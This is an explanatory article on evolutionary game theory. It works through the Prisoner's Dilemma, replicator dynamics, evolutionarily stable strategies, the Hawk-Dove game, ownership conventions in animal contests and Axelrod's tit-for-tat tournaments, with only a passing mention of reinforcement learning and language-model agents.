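# Cooperation and defection in evolutionary game theory, and what they suggest for training AI systems to cooperate

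## What are cooperation and defection, and how does a population come to favour one of them?

Evolutionary game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which behaviours spread through a population when individuals inherit or copy the behaviour of those that did well. Biologists developed much of it in the 1960s and 1970s to explain patterns such as the ratio of males to females and why animals show restraint in fights. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers later adopted it, and some AI researchers now use it to think about how programs will interact.

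To cooperate is to do what is better for the pair or the group but worse for oneself. To defect is to take the individually better option, leaving the others worse off. When strangers meet at random, play once and part, defection wins, because more successful behaviour spreads and defectors benefit from other people's cooperation without contributing anything themselves. Theorists have found a number of mechanisms that can sustain cooperation when added to this basic case, so García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, no longer count the existence of cooperation as an open puzzle.

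### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A payoff is the number a player receives from one encounter, given what both players did. A payoff matrix is the table of those numbers. A strategy is a rule that fixes what a player does in each situation of the game. In a game with one round and two options, the strategies are simply to cooperate or to defect.

The most famous such game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), police arrest two members of a criminal gang and hold them apart. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by giving the other away. A player receives T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. Common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each entry in the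 table is the payoff to the player on the left.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 (T) by defecting and 3 (R) by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 (P) by defecting and 0 (S) by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by defecting, though all would do better if all cooperated. Any numbers produce the same dilemma if T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, as it does here (3 against 2.5). This second requirement matters only when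 the same pair meets repeatedly, because it stops the two from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other.

*Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) gives a version that is easier to picture. Two people decide, separately and anonymously, whether to give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 dollars to themselves. If both give, each gains 10 dollars. If only one gives, the giver loses 5 and the other gains 15. Later theory mostly uses this form, with a benefit b to the recipient and a cost c to the giver, so that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Sigmund notes that the payoffs are supposed to reflect everything a player cares about, not just money, and that this may include the other player. The dilemma holds whenever the resulting payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S.

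### From reasoning to copying

Classical game theory assumes that each player chooses a strategy by reasoning about this table. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One difficulty with this approach is the regress that Traulsen and Hauert (2008) describe in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, in which A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, who is thinking about B. Another is that some games have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't specify which one the players should aim for.

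The evolutionary version doesn't require players to reason about the game, or even understand it. It replaces the two players with a large population of individuals, each with a fixed strategy, who meet at random and collect payoffs. These payoffs add up to fitness, which determines how many copies of a strategy appear in the next generation. This is still game theory because a strategy's fitness depends on what everyone else is doing. R. A. Fisher had used the same idea in 1930 to explain why species in which most males never mate still produce about as many males as females. Parents get more grandchildren from a child of whichever sex is scarcer.

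One generation of the Prisoner's Dilemma takes a few lines of arithmetic. Take a population of 1,000, of whom 900 cooperate and 100 defect.

- A cooperator meets a cooperator nine times in ten and a defector one time in ten, and so earns on average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.
- A defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.
- The cooperators together earn 900 × 2.7 = 2,430 and the defectors 100 × 4.6 = 460, which makes 2,890 in all, or 2.89 a head.

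Each strategy's share of the next generation equals its share of the total payoff. For cooperators that is 2,430 ÷ 2,890, or 84.1%. They have lost six points in one generation, although they still earned five-sixths of everything. Put as a rule, the new share is the old share times the strategy's fitness divided by the average fitness: 0.9 × 2.7 ÷ 2.89. Repeating the step gives this:

| Generation | Share cooperating | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
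|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75.3% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48.0% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16.0% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Selection favours strategies that score better than the others, whether or not everyone does well. The better-scoring strategy spread in every generation, yet the average payoff, shown in the last column, fell by almost two-thirds. Even the defectors were worse off at the end than at the start, because they had run out of cooperators to exploit.

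The speed of the collapse depends on how much the game contributes to fitness. If every individual also had a base fitness of 10 from other sources, cooperators would still decline, but their share would fall only to 88.7% in the first generation.

When the change from one generation to the next is small, a differential equation can stand in for the step-by-step rule. This is the replicator equation. With x for a strategy's share of the population, f for its fitness and f̄ for the average fitness, it reads

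dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

The share grows when the strategy does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. (Some writers also divide by f̄, which alters the speed and nothing else.) With only two strategies the equation simplifies. Let x be the share of cooperators, f their fitness and g the fitness of defectors. The average is then xf + (1 − x)g, and putting that into the equation gives

dx/dt = x (1 − x) (f − g)

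Which way a population moves therefore depends only on the sign of f − g, the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors'. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, f is 3x and g is 1 + 4x, so f − g is −1 − x, which is negative at every value of x.

### The same four numbers in another order

The lead can be written for any game of this type:

f − g = (R − T) x + (S − P) (1 − x)

R − T is what a player gains by cooperating rather than defecting against a cooperator, and S − P is the same gain against a defector. Both are negative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but reordering the payoffs can make one or both positive. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) sorts two-player games into four classes by the signs of these two differences. Assigning the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 to the payoffs in different orders produces all four classes.

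| Game | T | R | P | S | Cooperators' lead | Where the population ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 − x | All defect |
| Hawk-Dove | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 3x | A stable mixture, one-third cooperating |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3x − 1 | All cooperate from above one-third, all defect from below |
| Harmony | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 + x | All cooperate |

In the Hawk-Dove game, mutual defection is the worst outcome. Biologists use the game to model contests over food or territory, where the defector (the Hawk) fights, the cooperator (the Dove) backs down, and two Hawks injure each other. Researchers in other fields call a game with the same order of payoffs the snowdrift game. Two people are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck. The best reply is to do the opposite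 of what the other player does, so whichever behaviour is rare has the advantage. If only 10% of the population cooperate, a cooperator earns 1.2 and a defector 0.5, so cooperation spreads. If 90% cooperate, a cooperator earns 2.8 and a defector 4.5, so cooperation declines. The population settles where the two payoffs are equal, with one-third cooperating. Everyone then earns 1.67, well below the 3 that each would get if all cooperated.

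In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch something smaller alone. Neither gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but a cooperator risks being the only one who turns up for the stag. Each hunter does best by doing what the other does, so either behaviour has the advantage once it is common enough. With the payoffs used here, cooperation spreads if more than one-third of the population cooperates, and defection spreads if less than one-third does. At 40% cooperators, cooperating earns an average of 2.0 and defecting 1.8, so the population moves to full cooperation, where everyone earns 5. At 30%, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting 1.6, so the population moves to universal defection, where everyone earns 1. The two populations have the same payoffs and the same rule for copying, and differ only in their initial share of cooperators.

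The threshold depends on the payoffs. Traulsen and Hauert's general formula, in the letters used here, puts it at (P − S) ÷ (R − S − T + P). They call a behaviour risk-dominant if it wins from more than half of the possible starting points. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* describes defection as the risk-dominant choice in the Stag Hunt, but that is true only for some payoffs. With those in the table, cooperation is risk-dominant. Sigmund gives a related coordination game with a much higher threshold. Two players who both choose the first option get 2 each, two who both choose the second get 1 each, and a player who chooses the first alone loses 100 while the other gets nothing. The formula puts the threshold for the first option at 98%, so it can spread only if almost everyone already chooses it.

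Much of the disagreement about whether cooperation can evolve is about which of these tables describes the situation. Someone who has a Stag Hunt in mind will look for a way to start with enough cooperators. That would not help in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors become more common even when 99% of the population cooperates.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

There is a shortcut for finding where a population can come to rest without following it generation by generation. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy: roughly, one such that, if most of the population follows it, no rare alternative does better. (Maynard Smith gave Price the credit for the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* reprint his remark that Price was "better at having ideas than at publishing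 them".)

The exact definition has two parts. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to a player of strategy I who meets a player of strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

1. E(I, I) > E(J, I). Against the common strategy, the common strategy does better than the newcomer.
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J). The two do equally well against the common strategy, but the common strategy does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

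While the newcomer is rare, almost everybody meets the common strategy, so the second comparison matters only when the first is a tie. Suppose that two players who both choose A get 2 each, and that every other combination gives 1 each. A population in which everyone chooses B is in a Nash equilibrium, since no one gains by switching alone. A single A player earns 1, like everyone else, but as soon as two A players meet, they earn 2 and A starts to spread. B fails the second condition because E(B, A) is 1 and E(A, A) is 2.

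Every evolutionarily stable strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. A strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who switches alone does worse, is always evolutionarily stable. Some games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

Applying the test to the games above gives the same results as the arithmetic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is stable because a defector gets 1 against another defector, while a cooperator gets 0. Cooperation is not stable, because a cooperator gets 3 against another cooperator, while a defector gets 5. Both are stable in the Stag Hunt. Neither is stable in the Hawk-Dove game, but a mixed strategy that cooperates with probability one third meets the test's second condition and is stable.

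Maynard Smith and Price applied that condition a little loosely themselves. In the same paper's computer simulation of animal fights, they count a strategy named Retaliator as stable. Retaliator fights by the rules unless the opponent turns dangerous, while another strategy, Mouse, never fights dangerously. Each strategy earned 29.0 against itself and against the other, so they tie on both counts and Retaliator does not meet the strict definition. Selection therefore doesn't keep Mouse out, and the population can drift towards it, which can then let in strategies that exploit Mouse.

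The concept has two limits. First, as García and Traulsen point out, it does not describe the path to a stable state. Universal cooperation in the Stag Hunt is stable, but that does not explain how a population of defectors could get there. Second, a strategy is stable only against the alternatives that the modeller included. García and Traulsen warn that cooperation may evolve with one set of strategies and break down again once mutation produces a strategy outside the set. The replicator equation shares this second limit, because it can only change the shares of strategies already present. In the equation, a population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way forever, but it collapses once a single defector appears.

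### Genes, imitation and chance

The account so far applies whether animals or microbes inherit their strategies and successful types leave more offspring, or individuals imitate whoever is doing better. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that a simple imitation rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also leads to the replicator equation. Each player picks someone at random and compares their latest payoffs. If the other did better, the player switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators and defectors meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and the net flow between the two groups is also proportional to the gap in their average payoffs, which gives that equation.

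Other learning rules give other equations, and some of these allow bad strategies to survive. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that always does worse than some other strategy dies out, provided that all the strategies are present at the start. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2011 that this is not guaranteed under two rules that seem more rational than imitation because players compare all the available options.

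A single learner with no population to copy from can also drift towards behaviour that has worked well for it. Computer scientists use a form of this called reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's behaviour towards what earned more reward. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, to choose its actions.

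The equations also assume an infinite population, but in a small one chance affects which strategy spreads. Traulsen and Hauert analyse this with the Moran process, a standard model from genetics. At each step, a random draw weighted by fitness picks one individual to reproduce, and an unweighted draw picks one to die. Suppose ten individuals play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoff counting for a tenth of fitness and a fixed background of 1 for the rest. Their formula gives a lone defector among nine cooperators a 19% chance of taking over the population, compared with 10% for a newcomer whose strategy made no difference to fitness. A lone cooperator among nine defectors has about a 4% chance, whereas the replicator equation would lead one to expect zero.

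## How does the Hawk-Dove game work, and why do hawks not take over?

Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx are so long and point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight. Maynard Smith and Price opened their 1973 paper with these cases because natural selection would seem to favour males that have the most effective weapons and use them to the full, since the winner of a fight gets mates or territory.

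The usual explanation at the time for restraint in animal fights was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. That explanation requires selection to act on whole groups, which Maynard Smith and Price thought happened only in special circumstances. They looked instead for a reason restraint would benefit the individual animal.

The Hawk-Dove game is the simplest version of their answer. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that it is not the model in the 1973 paper. That paper used a computer simulation with five strategies. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith recalled inventing the two-strategy game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when "hawks" and "doves" were popular terms.

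### The payoffs

Two animals of the same species compete for a resource worth V extra offspring. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until the opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if the opponent attacks. An injury means C fewer offspring. The two animals are equally strong, and neither knows beforehand what the other will do.

- Two Hawks fight. Each has an even chance of gaining V and an even chance of losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.
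- A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource, V. The Dove leaves unhurt with 0.
- Two Doves display until one gives up. Each has an even chance of winning and nobody gets hurt, so each gets V/2 on average.

The table gives the payoff to the animal on the left, with numbers for V = 2 and C = 10.

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −4 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

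### Where the population settles

Let p be the share of Hawks. A Hawk earns on average p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a Dove earns (1 − p)V/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the Hawks' lead:

Hawk's payoff − Dove's payoff = (V − pC)/2

Hawks earn more than Doves while p is below V/C, and less once p is above it. If C is larger than V, the population therefore settles with a share V/C of Hawks. With V = 2 and C = 10, that share is 20%. A Hawk then earns an average of 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, and a Dove earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

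The next table shows two populations moving towards that point under the copying rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma example. Because payoffs here can be negative, each animal also has a base fitness of 5.

| Generation | Hawks, starting at 60% | Average payoff | Hawks, starting at 5% | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | −0.80 | 5.0% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 48.6% | −0.18 | 5.6% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 30.1% | 0.55 | 8.3% | 0.97 |
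| 10 | 23.9% | 0.72 | 12.1% | 0.93 |
| 20 | 20.8% | 0.78 | 17.5% | 0.85 |

Hawks don't take over because the more of them there are, the more often they meet each other. They don't disappear either, because a single Hawk in a population of Doves would earn 2, while each animal in an all-Dove population earns 1. Broom and Křivan (2016), in *Biology and Evolutionary Games*, use this to distinguish what is best for a population from what selection on individuals produces. In the example, selection leaves animals earning 0.2 less on average than they would if all were Doves, because one encounter in 25 is between two Hawks, and the pair loses 10 to injury.

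More dangerous weapons make for fewer Hawks. This is what happens if V stays at 2 and the cost of an injury rises:

| Cost of injury, C | Hawks | Encounters that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.98 |

As C rises, each fight does more damage, but fights become rarer so quickly that average fitness at the stable point rises. (Broom and Křivan write that it falls, but it rises under their own formula, V/2 × (1 − V/C).) Some Hawks remain however large C is, because a lone Hawk among Doves has no risk of injury.

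### When the prize is worth more than the injury

If V = 10 and C = 2, two Hawks get 4 each, two Doves get 5 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 10 and the Dove gets nothing. Fighting is better whatever the opponent does, so Hawks take over, and everyone ends up with 4 instead of 5.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In its letters, T is V, R is V/2, P is (V − C)/2 and S is 0. T > R > P holds for any positive V and C, so the only open question is whether P is above S, and it is whenever V exceeds C. (The extra condition for repeated play, that R should exceed the average of T and S, comes out as an exact tie. Two animals that took turns at winning would do as well as two that shared.)

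C is what an animal loses by fighting and getting hurt compared with walking away, so it depends on the animal's prospects as well as the severity of the wound. An animal that would have no chance to reproduce after walking away loses very little by getting hurt. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk would be the best strategy in their simulation if retreating unhurt were as bad as being seriously injured. Leimar and McNamara find that deadly fighting in nature fits this pattern. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, since at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and they injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge per fig.

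### Fixed types or animals that randomise

In a population with 20% Hawks, one animal in five might always fight, or every animal might fight one time in five. The average payoffs are the same, so the calculations so far apply to both cases.

The randomising version is evolutionarily stable because it meets the test's second condition, which applies when there is a tie. Against a newcomer that fights with a probability q other than V/C, a resident scores higher on average than another newcomer would. The difference is (C/2)(V/C − q)², which is always positive for such a q. For a newcomer that fights half the time, it is 5 × 0.3² = 0.45.

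It is hard to tell in the field whether each animal varies its own behaviour or different animals inherit different behaviours. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, describe Parker's work on male dung flies, which wait for females at a cow pat and have to decide when to leave for a fresher one. Many males compete at once rather than in pairs, but the same logic applies because the best time to leave depends on when the others leave. Parker found that males who left early and males who left late had equal mating success, as a stable mixture requires. He also saw individual males divide their time between the pat and the grass upwind of it, so each male varied its own behaviour in that respect. He did not know whether each male also varied its waiting time or whether some males inherited a tendency to wait longer than others.

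### Retaliation

Maynard Smith and Price's own solution was Retaliator. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pair of strategies. A win scored 60 points and a serious injury −100, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator averaged 29.0 points and a Hawk −18.1. Leimar and McNamara think the idea came from Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well.

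Maynard Smith and Parker report that J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves soon found another stable outcome in the same simulation, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. A Bully attacks, but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back. With the published payoffs, the mixture is stable at about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies. Both strategies then earn 20.4, while none of the other three can earn more than 19.5 against them. So the same animals with the same weapons could end up mostly restrained or mostly aggressive, depending on how their ancestors behaved.

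Doves can drift into a population of Retaliators, as Mouse could in the simulation. An occasional Hawk speeds this up because, with V = 2 and C = 10, a Dove that meets the Hawk gets 0 and a Retaliator gets −4. Retaliators protect the whole population from Hawks by fighting back, but only they risk injury by doing so. Once Doves make up more than five-sixths of the population, a Hawk averages more than the 1 that Doves and Retaliators get from each other, and Hawks can spread.

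### Letting ownership decide

Maynard Smith and Parker found a less wasteful way to avoid fights. Suppose one of the two animals, the owner, reached the resource first, and both know which one did. An animal can then follow a rule they called Bourgeois, which is to fight when it is the owner and yield when it is the intruder. The owner needn't be stronger or gain more from the resource.

Suppose almost every animal follows this rule, and each is the owner in half of its contests. The table shows what different strategies earn in such a population, again with V = 2 and C = 10.

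| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Hawk | 2 | −4 | −1.0 |
| Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fights one time in five | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Every alternative does worse in a population of Bourgeois, so Bourgeois is stable, as it is whenever C exceeds V. Such a population has no fights, and its average payoff is back at 1.0, the same as in a population of Doves. Without Bourgeois, making injuries ten times as harmful would still have left 2% Hawks.

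Bourgeois can also start to spread in a population that ignores ownership. Among 20% Hawks and 80% Doves, a lone Bourgeois animal averages 0.8, like everyone else. But two Bourgeois animals that meet average 1.0 each, while the Hawks and Doves together average only 0.2 against a Bourgeois opponent. This mixture is therefore no longer stable once animals can use ownership as a cue.

The reverse rule, under which owners yield and intruders fight, is stable for the same reasons and gives the same payoffs. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, compared the convention to tossing a coin. A Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, seems to follow the reverse rule. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (1998) describes how, when a spider driven from its hiding place enters another spider's, the owner leaves and displaces a third. But such cases are very rare,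 and the basic model doesn't explain why.

Grafen (1987) raised a more serious objection in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*. The table above assumes that everyone gets a turn as owner. But if territories last a long time, vacancies are rare and only owners breed, then an intruder that respects ownership may never breed. It has almost nothing to lose by fighting, so its C is close to zero, and the condition that C must exceed V fails. Grafen called this the desperado effect. When others respect ownership more faithfully, those without a territory have worse prospects and so more reason to fight.

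*From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) dealt with both problems by letting the value of a territory and an intruder's prospects depend on how much fighting there is. If many intruders die in fights, those that wait face a shorter queue for the next vacancy, which makes waiting more attractive. Owners get no such reason to back down. The researchers started from populations in which everyone fought and tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, injury risks and encounter rates. In 592 cases intruders came to respect ownership always or some of the time, in 398 everyone went on fighting, and in 10 the reverse rule evolved. In those ten, the background death rate of owners averaged 44 times that of intruders, which explains why the reverse rule is rare. The 398 cases in which fighting continued support Grafen's point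 that an available convention won't always end it.

### Judging the opponent's strength

Opponents are seldom equally strong, and differences in strength can also settle a contest without a fight. Suppose the larger animal wins 80% of fights and is ready to fight. A smaller one that fights back can expect 0.2V − 0.8C, which is −7.6 when V = 2 and C = 10. It does better to leave whenever C is more than a quarter of V. So an animal that can judge its opponent's strength will sometimes yield even where equally strong animals would all be Hawks. With V = 2 and C = 1, for example, the smaller animal can expect −0.4 from fighting.

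Many displays seem to serve this purpose. Red deer stags first approach each other, then roar, then walk side by side, and fight only if neither has withdrawn. Broom and Křivan cite a count in which 14 of 50 encounters ended in a fight. Funnel-web spiders shake the web they are contesting, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter one retreats. According to Maynard Smith, gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back can make it win.

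Animals can gain by bluffing with such signals. Mantis shrimps that have just moulted can't fight, yet they threaten intruders more often than other mantis shrimps do, and they often drive off much stronger intruders. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a feature such as a mane, which makes an animal look bigger than it is, will spread if opponents can't detect the deception. Selection then favours opponents that can detect it, though a population with a good deal of bluffing can still be stable.

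Animals may also appear to assess their opponents when they don't. In contests that Jim Marden and his colleagues staged between male damselflies, the fatter male won about 90% of the time at first, and 86% once they had added more contests. But damselflies store fat inside the body, where an opponent can't see it. If each male gives up after using a fixed proportion of its own reserves, the fatter one outlasts the other without either making a comparison. If males do assess each other, uneven contests should be short, whereas without assessment, contests should last longer when the loser has more fat left at the end. In contests of more than 500 seconds, the difference in strength accounted for 14% of the variation in length and the loser's remaining fat for 29%, but neither figure is high enough to settle which explanation is right.

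### Testing the ownership rule

The best-known test of Bourgeois began by accident. In an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*, Nick Davies recalled living in Wytham Woods near Oxford in the summer of 1976 and noticing male speckled wood butterflies defending patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When an intruder arrived, the two males spiralled upwards briefly and the intruder left, all within a few seconds. Davies netted owners, waited for another male to settle, and then released the original owner. The newcomer won every time, even if it had held the patch for only a minute or two. To check whether the net had weakened the owners, he released others onto empty patches, and they quickly settled there again.

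This looked like a pure convention. The species also escapes Grafen's objection, as he noted himself, because patches of sunlight come and go during the day and a male without one can soon find another. But the result did not hold up:

- Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunspots for an average of 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days.
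- In later field observations that Leimar and McNamara describe, an owner that had left for a while usually won its patch back.
- Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran experiments on two populations and concluded that ownership is not an arbitrary cue in this species. More aggressive males accumulate as residents, and winning makes them more likely to win again.
- Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that residents in a large enclosure got about twice as many matings as non-residents, so a sunspot can be worth a real fight.

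Davies now says he was "too quick to jump on arbitrary asymmetry". He thinks the intruders in his study gave up because sunspots were plentiful and another would soon be free.

Kokko and colleagues accept Kemp and Wiklund's results but not the wider conclusion that conventions don't matter. The theory is about whether an intruder is willing to fight, whereas most field studies record who wins. If intruders respect ownership, there may be no fight to record. One study of cichlid fish left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated.

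Swapping the roles of the same two animals is a better way to separate ownership from strength. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. The second male avoided any conflict when Kummer let him in. Kummer later repeated this with another female and the males' roles reversed, and again the first male to arrive kept her. The stronger male must therefore have given way at least once. This is good evidence for a convention in that pair, although a male that has already put effort into a female may also have slightly more to lose.

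### Is a Dove a cooperator?

Yielding is not always cooperation in the sense of giving something up to make the pair better off, even though the Dove takes the cooperator's place in the payoff table. With V = 2 and C = 10 again, a Dove that yields to a Hawk gets 0 instead of −4, and the Hawk gets 2 instead of −4. Both gain, so the Dove gives nothing up. A Dove that meets another Dove does give something up, because it gets 1 when it could have had 2 by attacking. But the other Dove gains only what the first gives up, and the pair gets 2 in total either way.

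An animal that doesn't know which type it will meet has to go by the average. On average, being a Dove instead of a Hawk lowers its own payoff by (V − pC)/2 and raises its opponent's by (V + pC)/2. When 10% of the population are Hawks, the animal loses 0.5 and its opponent gains 1.5, which is cooperation in the full sense. At 20% the animal loses nothing by being a Dove, and above 20% being a Dove is the selfish choice. Selection therefore increases the share of Doves only to 80%, because beyond that a Dove does worse than a Hawk. Going from 80% to 100% would take real cooperation, and nothing in this game sustains it.

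The ownership rule closes that gap without requiring a sacrifice from intruders, because an intruder gets 0 by yielding and would get −4 by fighting the owner. The rule doesn't work when the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If V = 10 and C = 2, for example, an intruder gets 4 by fighting and 0 by yielding, so it fights.

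## When does meeting again make cooperation pay?

A player who will never meet the other again loses nothing later by defecting now. If the two will probably meet again, a player who defects can lose the other's cooperation in future rounds. Biologists call cooperation that rests on this risk "direct reciprocity", and they study it with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, the same two players play another with probability w, the continuation probability. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten when w = 0.9.

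A single round allows only two strategies, but in a repeated game a player can respond to everything that has happened so far. Even players who remember only the last three rounds and never act at random have 2^70 (about a thousand billion billion) strategies to choose from. Nobody can compare them all, so the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked people to send in the ones they thought best.

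### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a contest between 14 computer programs, most of them written by experts in game theory. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Under the usual payoffs, each program earned 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

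The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, won with an average score of 504. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won on total points because it got so many opponents to cooperate. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds. The lowest-scoring of these averaged 472, and the best of the others averaged 401.

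Axelrod reported a second tournament in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He gave the 62 entrants his analysis of the first tournament, and this time he didn't tell them how long the matches would be. Tit for tat won again. He thought it succeeded because it was nice, retaliated at once, forgave as soon as the other player cooperated again, and was easy for other players to understand.

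In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) re-examined the scores from the first tournament to see how far the result depended on which programs had entered. The eight nice programs scored almost the same against each other, so their ranking depended mostly on how they did against two of the other programs, which Axelrod had called "kingmakers". Tit for tat scored 597 against each of these two, while the other seven nice programs averaged 277 against one and 343 against the other.

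Rapoport and colleagues then divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 possible draws, tit for tat won 11% of the time, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. But those two relied on knowing that matches ended after 200 rounds. They cooperated with nice opponents for 198 rounds and then defected twice, which earned them 600 points to tit for tat's 595. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program and usually lost it by a few points. Nice programs won 99.7% of these tournaments, so the evidence for being nice is much stronger than the evidence for tit for tat in particular.

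In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs running again. In 25,000 repetitions of the tournament, tit for tat won 63% of the time and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so a different program could easily have won Axelrod's tournament. The field also suited tit for tat, because programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to get along with tit for tat after it won the first tournament. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies, tit for tat still won most of the time. When they added all 209 newer strategies, none of the 1980 programs finished above 16th, and a strategy trained with an evolutionary algorithm won.

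Other large tournaments had similar results. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit for tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament between 176 strategies. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found that no strategy did well in all of them.

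### How likely another meeting has to be

A tournament tests a strategy against one set of opponents. In an evolving population, the opponents change as successful strategies spread, so it matters more whether a strategy can persist once it is common. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, worked out whether tit for tat can do this.

Tit for tat looks only at the last move, so at any moment it is about to do one of two things. A player who cooperates whenever tit for tat is about to cooperate will do so in every round and score the same as tit for tat. Any player who hopes to do better must therefore defect at some point. After that, the player can either keep defecting or cooperate once to make peace and then defect again. If neither of these plans beats tit for tat, nothing does. The expected totals against a tit for tat player are:

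- Tit for tat: R/(1 − w)
- Always defecting: T + wP/(1 − w)
- Alternating, starting with a defection: (T + wS)/(1 − w²)

Comparing the first total with each of the others shows that tit for tat resists invasion when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

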